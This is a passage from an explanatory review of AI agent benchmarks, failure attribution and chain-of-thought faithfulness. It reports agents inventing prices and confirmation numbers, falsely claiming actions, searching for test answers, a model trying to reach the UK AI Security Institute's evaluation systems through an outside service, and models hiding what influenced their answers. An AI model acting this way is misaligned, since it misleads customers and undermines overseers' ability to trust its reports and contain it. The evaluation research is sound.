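When Kirgis and colleagues left out the 25 flawed tasks, the mean pass^5 of the 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. They conclude that the benchmark had brought out only about half of the agents' capability.

The arithmetic suggests a more modest conclusion, that the score nearly doubled because removing the 25 flawed tasks halved the number of tasks and left the total credit almost unchanged. If the 20.8% is an average over all 50 tasks, the typical agent earned credit worth 50 × 0.208, or 10.4 tasks. On the 25 remaining tasks it earned 25 × 0.400, or 10.0 tasks. The flawed tasks had therefore contributed 0.4 of a task between them, an average pass^5 of 1.6%.

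The tasks themselves provide good evidence that they were flawed. An answer key that requires a forbidden cancellation is wrong regardless of how agents score. The Amazon team mentioned earlier also flagged 20 of the same 25 tasks. The rise in the average is not evidence of flaws, because removing the hardest half of any benchmark would raise its average even if every task were sound.

Nor does the 40.0% show how agents would do if somebody repaired the flawed tasks. Let $p$ be the mean pass^5 on the repaired tasks. The score on the full benchmark would be

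$$\frac{10.0 + 25p}{50} = 0.20 + 0.5p$$

The score would be 40% only if the repaired tasks were about as hard as the others. It would be 20% if agents failed every repaired task and 70% if they passed every one.

The search was also much less likely to find tasks that agents pass for bad reasons, because the rubric told the language models to stop as soon as they saw that a run had passed. τ-bench has such tasks. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent that returns only empty responses, and it passed 38% of the airline tasks. In some tasks, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, so the correct final database is an unchanged one.

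The empty agent does the same thing every time, so its pass^5 should also be 38%, well above the 20.8% average of the 13 real models. The agent might do even better on the 25 remaining tasks, because in 13 of them the customer pushes for something that the policy doesn't allow. Cao and colleagues found another source of undeserved credit in τ-bench. The simulated customer sometimes ends the conversation in the same message that confirms an action, so the agent never carries it out and passes by accident.

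*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes the grading of τ-bench as rigorous and deterministic. The grading is deterministic, but it will repeat the same errors if the answer key is wrong.

The study shows that failures on half of the tasks were poor evidence that the agents couldn't do them, and that 20.8% was not a fair measure of the agents' reliability. It doesn't show that the agents were twice as capable as they had seemed. Reading a random sample of passing runs as carefully as the failures would have given a better idea of how far the errors in the two directions cancel out.

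### Similar scores, different conduct

Kirgis and colleagues then asked whether a good score would predict good work for a real airline, where customers will try to talk the agent into exceptions. They ran the persuasion scanner described earlier on the 13 tasks with pushy customers. Persuasion resistance is the share of runs in which the agent did not give in.

Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in to persuasion. Both models fail many tasks, and pass^5 counts every failure the same, whereas an airline would distinguish failures that leave a passenger without help from those that give away money. Thirteen tasks are a small basis for comparing models. The rate of giving in should also be reported with a pass rate, because an agent that never replies would never give in.

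On coding benchmarks, too, a solution can pass without being useful. Kirgis and colleagues cite a METR study in which software project maintainers would have rejected nearly half of the solutions that passed SWE-bench's tests, often because the code was hard to read or didn't meet project standards. The tests were not designed to measure those qualities, so the pass rate overstates the share of work a company can hand over.

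Scores carry even less information about whether agents act safely. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a web benchmark gives zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. In their flight-booking runs, some agents paid with the wrong card. Kirgis and colleagues report that some agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount.

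Harmful steps also occur in runs that pass. Kirgis and colleagues cite a study of web agents in which nearly 40% of successful tasks involved a policy violation. Cao and colleagues, whose count of hidden violations on τ-bench came up earlier, recalculated the success rates so that a run counts only if it passes and a judge finds no violation on six measures. These include following the policy, reporting data accurately and doing what the agent claims to have done. The retail results were:

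| Model | Success rate | Success without violations | pass^4 | pass^4 without violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 58% | 24% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 46% | 3% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 31% | 4% |

Mistral's model has a higher ordinary success rate than Kimi but scores lower once violations count. Mistral's model often invented prices and confirmation numbers. GPT-5 tended to promise an action, get the customer's agreement, and then never make the tool call. The benchmark may still record a success in such a run, even though the customer leaves believing that the airline has done something it hasn't.

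The stricter figures are probably too harsh for some purposes. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their rule gives a slightly misquoted policy the same weight as an unauthorised refund. But they read all 131 airline successes that the judge had rejected and agreed with the judge in about 94 to 95% of cases, so most of the violations were real.

### Would better benchmarks be enough?

Most of the errors described so far are faults in a benchmark, and many of these can be found and fixed without reading transcripts. Zhu and colleagues found without transcripts that an empty response passes 38% of the airline tasks. Anyone who compares τ-bench's answer key with its policy can find the forbidden cancellations. Zhu and colleagues used findings like these to write a checklist for benchmark designers, and applying it to CVE-Bench reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage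 points.

But designers can't foresee every shortcut, as Kirgis and colleagues argued earlier, and the Center's experience supports them. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recounts that the Center's instructions for Cybench hadn't told agents not to search for the answers. Its instructions for CVE-Bench ruled out any further research, even though the staff thought it reasonable for an agent to download a program's source code. The staff noticed both problems while searching transcripts for cheating.

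Cutting off the internet stops agents from looking up answers, but it also stops them from installing software and reading documentation, which a human expert would do. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline but lets agents in its cybersecurity tests install packages and visit approved sites. It plans to keep monitoring how agents try to use the internet, because the right restrictions may change with new models.

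Sometimes a task is broken and nobody knows. The UK AI Security Institute once ran a cybersecurity task that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model kept looking for a workaround and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach the Institute's own evaluation systems. The attempt failed but set off a security alert. A score would have shown only that the model didn't solve the task.

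Better design should make such surprises rarer, but it can't show that a particular score is free of them, because that depends on what the agents did in those runs. Even the checklist by Zhu and colleagues includes inspecting odd results in trial runs, such as easy tasks that agents consistently fail, so improving benchmarks and reading transcripts are not entirely separate options.

### Aren't outcomes what matter?

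Someone could accept all of this and still not care how an agent gets its results. On this view, an agent that solves a problem in a way the designer didn't expect has shown ingenuity, and employers pay for results. Evaluators who worry about serious mistakes should
write separate tests for them.

Kirgis and colleagues reply that a benchmark exists to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, so it matters whether the shortcut would also work there. An agent can pass the test by copying the official repair for an old bug, but a new bug has no repair to copy yet. An agent can consult an online programming reference both in the test and at work, and CAISI counts this as legitimate. The objection is therefore right about shortcuts that exist in real work and that the employer would accept. A reader usually needs the transcript to tell whether the agent took such a shortcut.

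The objection also depends on the grader checking the outcomes that matter. τ-bench compares databases, which don't include what the agent told the customer. If an agent correctly leaves a booking unchanged but tells the passenger a refund is on its way, the passenger may wait weeks for money that isn't coming. An employer who cares only about results would still want to know about that.

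## Finding the step that caused a failure

To fix an agent that refunded the wrong booking, an airline's developers first need to find where the run went wrong. Researchers call this failure attribution. Given the record of a failed run with $n$ steps, a method must identify the decisive step, which is the earliest step whose error led to the failure. If several agents shared the work, it must also identify the agent responsible. Failure attribution examines one run at a time, while the process measures described earlier can help identify what failed runs have in common.

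### What makes a step decisive

Suppose a passenger with bookings to Rome and Oslo asks for a refund of her cancelled Rome flight. The airline has one agent that talks to passengers and another that checks refunds before payment.

| Step | Agent | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Service agent | Lists her bookings; the tool returns Rome, "cancelled by airline", and Oslo, "on time" |
| 2 | Service agent | Requests a refund for the Oslo booking |
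| 3 | Checking agent | Approves the request, which sends the money |
| 4 | Service agent | Tells her that it has refunded the Rome flight |

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the decisive step by imagining a correction. They keep every step before the mistake, replace the mistaken action with a correct one, and let the later steps adjust so that they are correct too. Let $\tau$ be the failed run, $\tau^{(t)}$ the run with the mistake at step $t$ corrected, and $Z$ a function that is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The decisive step is

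$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau) = 1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0\,\}$$

In the example this is step 2. Correcting step 3 would also have saved the run, but step 2 comes first.

Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, look for a set of steps instead. A step belongs to the set if it contains an error that contributes to the failure and that nobody corrects later. Steps 2 and 3 both qualify. A step can qualify even if correcting it alone wouldn't make the run succeed, because Yeh and colleagues think that complex failures often come from several errors. They also point out that annotators can't really check whether a correction would have worked, since they have no perfect replacement action and can't regenerate the rest of the run.

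*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant of the single-step definition, in which the failure step is the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. Here that is step 3, because the checking agent could still have rejected the request after step 2.

The choice matters to the airline because a developer told "step 2" will work on how the service agent selects bookings, while one told "step 3" will work on the checks.

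### Who&When

Zhang and colleagues used their definition to build Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs released in May 2025. The tasks are questions from AssistantBench and a similar benchmark, GAIA, and answering them requires research and tool use. In 126 of the runs, a program called CaptainAgent assembled a team of agents for the task. These runs have at most ten steps each. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and have between 5 and 130 steps.

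Three experts divided the runs among themselves. For each run, they named the responsible agent and the decisive step, explained the mistake, and marked whether they were sure. They were unsure about 15 to 30% of their labels. They discussed these until everyone agreed, then checked one another's work. The labelling took 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per run.

The researchers then had GPT-4o search for the same steps in three ways:

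- Whole log at once: the model reads everything and names an agent and a step.
- Step by step: the model reads the log in order and stops at the first step it considers a mistake.
- Binary search: the model says which half of the log contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step is left.

These are the results when the model didn't know the right answer to the task:

| Method | Agent, short runs | Agent, long runs | Exact step, short runs | Exact step, long runs |
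|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Whole log at once | 51.1% | 53.4% | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 26.0% | 32.8% | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Binary search | 30.1% | 36.2% | 16.6% | 6.9% |

On the short runs, all three methods did worse than a random guess at naming the exact step. Giving the methods the right answer helped, and raised the step-by-step method's accuracy to 25.5%. The paper's headline figures average over short and long runs, with and without the answer, and come from different methods. Reading the whole log identified the correct agent 53.5% of the time, and going step by step identified the correct step 14.2% of the time.

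Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to what each task requires. Naming the agent means comparing what several agents did, which is easier with the whole conversation in view. To name the step, the model has to find one detail in a long log, which is hard. Reading the log in small portions makes this easier, but the model then has to choose a step before it has seen the consequences.

Long runs are hard for the two methods that read in portions because each decision adds a chance of error. Suppose a model judging one step at a time wrongly flags 5% of sound steps. If the decisive step is number 25, the model has a $0.95^{24}$, or 29%, chance of passing the 24 sound steps before it without a false alarm. Binary search needs about six decisions to find one step among 50. If each is right 80% of the time, all six are right only 26% of the time. In the longest runs in Who&When, with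 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found the decisive step close to 0% of the time.

Combining methods helped somewhat. GPT-4o first read the whole log to choose an agent, then went step by step through only that agent's actions. This raised its accuracy in finding the exact step that caused the failure to 12.3% in the long runs.

### Giving the judge what the agents saw

The Who&When logs record what each agent wrote, but not the input it received. In the refund example, such a log wouldn't show whether the checking agent had seen that the Oslo flight was on time or had seen only the words "refund for cancelled flight". If it had seen only those words, it did its job on bad information. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the Who&When runs, a developer couldn't reliably attribute the failure from the log.

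Chen and colleagues' benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs with the full input to every step. The runs come from CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and SWE-agent, a single agent for coding tasks. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o investigate the failures by listing all the outputs and then opening the input and output of any step. When GPT-4o had the correct answer to the task, it named the responsible agent in 65.9% of runs and the exact step in 30.3%.

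Without the inputs and the description of the system, the figures fell to 54% and 17%. The paper describes the difference for the exact step as a 76% improvement. That figure is relative, and the gain is 13 percentage points, which is still large for just keeping a better record. A version that also replayed up to three suspected steps from the record, each with a correction, reached 33.3%.

The benchmark also complicates the explanation from Who&When, because reading the whole log at once was better than going step by step for finding the exact step too (28.1% against 16.7%). Chen and colleagues suggest that their longer inputs overwhelmed the model when it read the log in growing portions. The best way to present a log seems to depend on the length of its steps as well as on the question.

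Early mistakes were especially hard to find. In the Magentic-One runs, accuracy was 8% when the decisive step fell in the first third of the run and 52% when it fell in the last third. A bad plan may look reasonable until a search fails twenty steps later, and the failed search is much easier to spot.

### Following each error to the end

Annotators for *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found 381 errors in 50 failed runs, or between seven and eight per run. Each run had one critical error. The agents later repaired 62% of the others, and another 7% remained but had no effect. A method that stops at the first mistake will therefore often stop at a harmless one.

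Their method, TrajDebug, tracks what became of each error in three stages:

1. A language model checks each step for a conflict with the task instructions, the earlier steps, the feedback from the environment or the step itself. It must quote both the mistaken text and the text it conflicts with, or the method discards the finding. To keep the input short, the model sees the current step in full and distant steps only in summary.
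2. The method groups findings about the same matter and asks whether the agent resolved the error and whether it left a mark on the outcome. An irreversible action leaves such a mark, and so does a repair that used up more than half of the run.
3. The model chooses the critical step from the errors that left a mark.

In the refund example, the first stage could use the quote "Oslo, on time" as evidence against the request to refund Oslo. The second would show that nobody corrected the request and that the payment went out.

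Qi and colleagues tested TrajDebug on seven sets of failed runs, including 486 runs they had newly labelled. Using Qwen3-235B, it found the exact step that caused the failure 34.1% of the time on average. Qwen3-235B scored 25.7% when asked directly for the step, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of seven models asked directly, scored 31.3%. TrajDebug's advantage was clearer on very long runs. On coding runs from SWE-Bench Pro, which average 120 steps, it scored 24.4%, against 17.4% for the best directly prompted models. On customer-service runs from τ²-bench, it was nearly level with Gemini, at 52.8% against 52.5%.

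### Learning without labelled steps

Labelling steps is slow, so some researchers have tried to learn from runs for which they know only the outcome.

Yeh and colleagues trained a small network called OAT on about 100 successful runs. They turn each step into a vector by averaging a language model's activations over the step's text. The network learns how these vectors usually change over a successful run. Given a failed run, it predicts what each vector should have been, and a step gets a high score if its actual vector is far from the prediction.

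On failed runs from the same benchmark as the training runs, OAT had an F1 score of 0.44 for finding the contributing steps, compared with 0.18 for GPT-5. But a standard outlier detector that looked at each step separately reached 0.41, so modelling the course of the run added little by this measure. On Who&When, OAT included the decisive step among its top three guesses in 45.1% of runs. This sounds better than it is, because many of those runs are short. Only 15.0% of the guesses were right, against 13.7% for a randomly chosen step. (Its ranking of all the steps was more convincing, with an AUC of 0.76.)

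OAT takes only about a second per run, but like AgentLens it can penalise a sound step for being unusual. It can also miss a wrong booking code, which looks much like a right one.

*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents SOAP, a method that learns from failed runs. It relies on most steps in a failed run still being ordinary. SOAP collects the vectors of all the steps and finds the directions along which they vary. In a selected band of these directions, ordinary steps tend to have large components and mistaken steps small ones, so SOAP gives steps with small components a high error score $S$.

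The trouble is that the consequences of a mistake can look worse than the mistake. In the refund example, the false message at step 4 might get the highest score. SOAP therefore passes part of each score back to the earlier steps that the later one drew on:

$$\tilde{S}_i = S_i + \gamma B_i$$

Here $B_i$ is a weighted average of the scores of the steps after step $i$. The weights come from the language model's attention, which indicates how strongly the model drew on step $i$ when processing each later step. The constant $\gamma$ sets how much the later scores count.

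With Qwen3.5-9B as the language model, SOAP found the exact step in 47.6% of the short Who&When runs and 34.5% of the long ones, while OAT scored 16.7% and 10.1%. Passing the scores back raised SOAP's result from 39.2% to 47.6% on short runs, but only from 33.3% to 34.5% on long runs, which is one more correct answer in 87 attempts. SOAP still uses some step labels, because Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues chose the band, $\gamma$ and other settings on a labelled fifth of the data, which included about a dozen long runs.

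A related method needs no new training. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares a model with its earlier version from before reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour. If the trained model finds an action less likely than the earlier version did, training has presumably discouraged that sort of action. The paper reports that, on Who&When, this signal performs nearly as well as a method trained for the task.

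### Signs of the mistake inside the model

In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked whether models that name the wrong step still represent the right one internally. They fed the Who&When logs to seven small open models, recorded the activations at the end of each step, and trained a probe (a simple classifier) to distinguish mistaken steps from the rest. When prompted, Qwen 2.5 7B named the right step in at most 14.3% of the short runs, while a probe on its activations found it in 47.6%. On the long runs, the figures were 7.1% and 28.6%.

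Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models internally identify the mistaken step but fail to name it in their answers. They found attention heads (small components that direct the model to parts of its input) that tended to focus on the mistaken step, and fed the step those heads picked out into the components that write the answer. This usually improved the models' answers, although for Qwen 7B on the long runs accuracy rose only from 7.1% to 10.7%.

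The gap between the probe and the prompted model is real, but saying that the model "knows" which step caused the failure may be too strong. Unlike the prompted model, the probe learned from labelled mistakes. Decisive steps also tend to come early, at about step 16 on average in long runs, which have a mean length of 52 steps, and certain agents make more of them. A probe could therefore use a step's position or speaker without recognising the error. Zheng and colleagues don't compare it with a classifier that sees only those two cues. Even the probe on a model with half a billion parameters found 36.5% of the decisive steps in short runs, which makes it more plausible that the probes rely on a simple cue.

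### Which results are comparable

Only results on the same runs with the same labels can be compared directly. Who&When has the most of these:

| Method | Runs tested (short, long) | Exact step, short runs | Exact step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, step by step | 126, 58 | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, asked directly | 126, 58 | 46.8% | 27.6% |
| TrajDebug | 126, 58 | 48.4% | 22.4% |
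| SOAP | half of each | 47.6% | 34.5% |
| Probe on Qwen 2.5 7B | about 63, 28 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted | about 63, 28 | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, prompted | about 63, 28 | 46.0% | 39.3% |

Much of the progress since 2025 has come from better general models. The specialised methods perform as well with much smaller models, so they cost less to run. The results in the table are too uncertain to show which method is best on the long runs. For example, Opus 4.8's score of 39.3% is 11 out of 28 runs, with a 95% interval of roughly 24% to 58%.

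Results from the other datasets don't belong in this table. TraceElephant defines the decisive step differently and gives the judge more information. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues also tested SOAP on TraceElephant, but they removed the inputs, so their scores there aren't comparable with those of Chen and colleagues. Datasets can also differ in what they count as a step. Who&When sometimes splits one decision by Magentic-One into several steps, so its long runs average 52 steps but only about 29 model calls.

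### What the numbers are worth

In a run of 50 steps, a random guess finds the exact step 2% of the time, so an accuracy of 35% is far better than chance. A tolerance changes this quickly. If a guess counts as correct when it is within $d$ steps of the label, a random guess in a run of $n$ steps succeeds with probability

$$\frac{n(2d+1) - d(d+1)}{n^2}$$

For 50 steps this is 5.9% with a tolerance of one step and 20.8% with a tolerance of five.

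Zhang and colleagues scored the long Who&When runs with a tolerance. When guesses within five steps of the label counted as correct, GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 43.1% when it read the whole log and 33.6% when it went step by step. They left out the short runs because a tolerance would inflate those scores, but it also inflates the scores on long runs. In a long run of median length, 32 steps, a random guess lands within five steps of the label 31% of the time. Most of the improvement therefore comes from counting more guesses as correct. TraceElephant's rules also include a score with a tolerance, but Chen and colleagues report only exact matches.

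At the other end of the scale, 100% isn't a realistic target because people disagree about the labels. Qi and colleagues had three annotators label every run, and their agreement on the exact step was 0.91 on τ²-bench and 0.67 on SWE-Bench Pro, measured by a version of kappa for several raters. With so many steps to choose from, chance agreement is tiny, so 0.67 means that two annotators chose the same step about two thirds of the time. A method that agreed with people as well as they agree with each other would score about 67% there, and TrajDebug scores 24.4%. Chen and colleagues report a similar 0.64 for the step and 0.72 for the agent. (They also describe dividing the runs among their annotators in that round, so it isn't clear how many runs the figures cover.)

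The accuracy a developer needs depends on what happens after a wrong answer. Suppose the decisive step is equally likely to be any of 50, and the developer recognises it on sight. Reading from the beginning takes 25.5 steps on average. If the developer first checks the step a method predicts, and reads the other 49 only if it is wrong, the average is $26 - 25p$, where $p$ is the method's accuracy. The average is then 24 steps at 9% accuracy, 17 at 35% and 9 at 67%. So today's methods reduce the developer's reading by about a third, but they aren't accurate enough for a system that changes its own prompts without anyone checking the diagnosis.

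Qi and colleagues tested whether a diagnosis helps an agent on its next attempt. They gave GLM-5.1 feedback on its failed runs and had it retry the tasks. Judging from their percentages, 57 runs had failed, and the retry succeeded in 28 cases with TrajDebug's feedback, 24 with feedback from a directly prompted model and 20 with a general reflection on the run. More precise diagnoses may help a little, but the main comparison doesn't include retries without feedback, some of which would have succeeded by luck.

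A developer who wants to know which agent to improve does not need to find the exact step that caused each failure. Across all the long Who&When runs, all three methods used with GPT-4o correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one responsible for the most failures, though they usually got the exact step wrong.

### When no single step is to blame

The definition in Who&When lets every step after the correction be correct too. Taken literally, it would make the first mistake decisive in almost every run, however trivial. Suppose the service agent had misspelt the passenger's name in a search and fixed it one step later. If we correct the spelling and let everything afterwards go right, the passenger gets her refund, so the misspelling counts as decisive. The experts clearly didn't label runs this way. They looked for the mistake that led directly to the failure, which takes judgment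 when a run contains seven or eight errors.

The obvious fix is to correct one step and let the agent continue as it normally would. Under this test, the misspelling is no longer decisive, because correcting it wouldn't prevent the Oslo refund. But some failures then have no decisive step. Suppose the airline also owes the passenger a €40 baggage fee, and the service agent both forgets the fee and chooses the wrong booking. Correcting the booking leaves the refund €40 short, and adding the fee still leaves the wrong flight refunded. Neither correction alone makes the run succeed, so neither mistake counts as decisive, even though both are obvious. An agent may also continue differently each time, so a correction might work in only some attempts, and measuring how many requires rerunning the agent repeatedly.

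Missed chances to recover cause the opposite problem. In the refund example, failure becomes inevitable at step 3 because the money has gone. But an agent that is only answering a question can change its answer until it submits it, so on a strict reading its failure becomes inevitable only at the last step. Chen and colleagues avoid this by considering each agent's role. If a checker is supposed to catch a mistake and doesn't, the checker's step is decisive. That works for the airline's two agents, but a single agent with no assigned check has no obvious step at which it should have noticed its mistake.

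A developer could avoid much of this by asking for more than one step. TrajDebug already lists errors, with quotations and a note on whether the agent repaired each one, before it picks one as the cause of the failure. For the refund with the missing baggage fee, the full list would be more useful than that one error, because the airline has two things to fix.

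## Whether an agent's stated reasons are its real reasons

Once the airline's developers know that the service agent went wrong by picking the Oslo booking, they will want to know why it picked that one. Suppose the agent had written "Oslo is the cancelled flight" just before its request. It looks as if the agent misread the status, so the developers might make cancellations easier to see in the tool's output. But that change won't help much if the agent picked Oslo because it came last in the list.

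Researchers call a stated reason faithful if it matches what influenced the model (the basis of the decision, as defined earlier). The agent may not write down what influenced it, and the reader may never receive what the agent wrote.

### The reasons a deployer receives

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This text, often called a chain of thought, can be much longer than the answer. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, customers can't see the raw text. They can request a summary, but may have to verify their organisation before they get one. Anthropic also omits the text by default on Claude 5 and later models and offers a summary on request. Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, which covers the older Claude 4 models, explains that a different model writes the summary.

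Reasons can reach the airline's record in five forms:

| Form | Who writes it, and when | Does the airline receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reasoning | The model, before it acts | Not normally from OpenAI or Anthropic; yes with an open-weight model |
| Summary of the reasoning | A summarising model, from the raw text | If the airline asks for it |
| Commentary | The model, in messages between actions | Yes, as ordinary output |
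| Reason field | The model, as part of a tool call | If the airline adds such a field |
| Later explanation | The model, when someone asks | Yes |

The sentence "The airline cancelled this flight, so the fare is refundable" would usually be commentary. The agent may first have written several paragraphs that the airline never sees.

If the passenger's word is missing from a summary, the airline can't tell whether the agent or the summariser left it out. There may also be no summary at all. In a developer forum thread, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, someone apparently on OpenAI's staff acknowledges that the older o3 models sometimes returned none, particularly when the request included tools, as agents' requests nearly always do.

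Withheld reasoning can also influence later steps. OpenAI's newer models can reuse reasoning from earlier in a conversation, but OpenAI notes that its customers, such as the airline, cannot read it. If the refund agent concluded at step 1 that the passenger sounded honest, that conclusion may still be in the model's input at step 3. The airline can store the reasoning in encrypted form and send it back, but it cannot read the whole input to the refund decision.

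An airline that wants the raw reasoning text can run an open-weight model, which anyone can download. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that the company's open models write their reasoning to a separate channel. It also tells developers to drop this reasoning from the history after the final answer, so the logging software has to save it first.

Any model can easily be asked to explain a decision afterwards, but *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that it produces the explanation in the same way as any other answer, without access to the process that led to the decision. If the airline asks the agent the next day why it refunded a passenger, the agent can read the transcript and compose a sensible explanation, much as an outsider could.

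Such explanations can still be useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of one decision helped other models, on average, predict its decisions in related cases. However, about 7% of explanations from leading models led every predictor to the wrong answer. For example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it steered the car into the men.

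### Planting a cue

The standard test of faithfulness adds a detail to the model's input that shouldn't affect its decision. Suppose the airline lets its agent decide whether a long delay deserves a voucher, and the agent turns a passenger down. The airline then repeats the request with a note in the booking that she is a gold member. This time the agent grants the voucher and writes, "A five-hour delay is a serious disruption." The note seems to have changed the decision, but the agent doesn't mention it.

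A researcher repeats this over many cases and calculates

$$F = \frac{\text{changed answers where the reasoning mentions the cue}}{\text{all answers that changed to match the cue}}$$

Suppose 60 of 200 decisions change and the agent mentions the gold membership in 15 of those 60. $F$ is then 15/60, or 25%, because it excludes the 140 decisions that didn't change.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reviews the early experiments. Turpin and others (2023) added biases to prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an expert or by giving worked examples in which the position of the correct answer followed a pattern. The biases shifted models' answers on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but the models didn't mention the biases in their explanations.

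Lanham and others (2023) kept the question the same but cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it, then checked whether the answer changed. If a model gives the same answer after its reasoning is corrupted, the answer can't have depended much on that text. How much answers depended on the reasoning varied considerably between tasks.

In 2025, Chen and others at Anthropic inserted six kinds of hint into multiple-choice exam questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so long reasoning was not necessarily honest. In a further experiment, models trained to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

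How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint. Young describes a study of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles in which the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

### Results from 2026

Young repeated the Anthropic test on 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed 10,276 answers. In these cases, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale), so the low figures from 2025 don't apply to reasoning models in general.

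Young also counted keywords separately in the reasoning and in the visible answers, and found that about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint but only 28.6% of the answers did. Young takes this as a sign that models recognise a hint's influence and then suppress it. A simpler explanation is that answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, an airline that stores only the visible text would lose most of these acknowledgements.

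Those models answered exam questions and had no tools. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested a situation closer to an agent's. They asked 15 open-weight models about matters such as a county's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The input contained a cue about the user's preferences, such as whether the user was liberal or conservative. The cue appeared in identical wording either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. It was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference.

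They looked for something more specific than a mention. The reasoning had to record a decision to tailor the answer to the preference. Let $C$ be the share of answers that follow the cue and $V$ the share of those in which the model records this decision. The share of all answers that follow the cue without such a record is then

$$U = C(1 - V)$$

If 50 of 100 answers follow the cue and the model records the decision in 20 of those 50, $V$ is 20/50, or 40%, and $U$ is 30/100, or 30%.

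All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the cue came from a tool. The difference in $V$ ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The difference in $U$ was smaller, at 3 to 21 points, partly because some models rarely followed cues from tools. All the models also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material.

This is a problem for readers of agent transcripts, because agents get most of their evidence from tools. A refund agent may well mention that a passenger is a gold member if she writes it herself, but if the fact is in her booking record instead, it may affect the decision without appearing in the reasoning. The experiment wasn't a full agent run, though, because the researchers wrote the tool call themselves and the model only continued from its result.

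Asking for better reasons didn't reliably help. Gema and colleagues instructed the models to name the source of each relevant piece of information and explain how it shaped the answer. This reduced the gap in $U$ between tool results and user messages for seven models and increased it for four. In four of the seven models where the gap shrank, it did so mostly because the models became less open about cues in the user's message.

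They also had GPT-5.6 Luna judge from the transcripts whether a model had tailored its answer, which it did with an AUC between 0.71 and 0.73. Access to the model's reasoning raised the AUC by 0.01 to 0.02 when the cue was in the user's message, but made no detectable difference when the cue came from a tool. The reasoning helped a weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, slightly in both cases.

### Why an omission proves little

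$1 - F$ can overstate how often a model hides its reasons, because it also counts answers that the hint's content didn't influence. When a model is nearly undecided between options, a small change to the prompt can change its answer, whatever the change contains. On a question with four options, an answer that moves at random lands on the hinted option about a third of the time. In Young's study, the hints seemed to change 29% of the answers. If random movement accounted for 3 of those 29 percentage points, the model would have had no influence to report for about a tenth of the changed answers.

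Coincidental matches are more likely in the test by Gema and colleagues. Each scenario appears with both preferences, so a model that ignored the cue and always took the same side would match it half the time. The models matched it between 43% and 58% of the time. The researchers reduced this problem by leaving out cases where the model had already taken a firm position without the cue, but some of the unrecorded "adoption" is probably still coincidence. If models give less weight to tool results, coincidence could also explain part of the gap between tools and user messages.

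Graders also disagree about what counts as an acknowledgement. Young reports that three ways of grading the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. In Gema and colleagues' study, a second judge found more recorded decisions than the first for every model, although its results confirmed the main pattern.

A stated reason can omit a real cause without being deceptive. A person who approves a voucher might sincerely say that the delay was serious, without noticing that the passenger's status made them more generous. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) gives an example that nobody planted. A model had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses when the show was first in the list, but in only 4 of 30 when it was last. A reason that mentioned the show's fame could be true and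 still leave out the most important cause, the show's position in the list.

If the agent does not mention gold membership, an airline should therefore not conclude that the membership had no effect, or that the agent concealed an effect.

### When the task needs the reasoning

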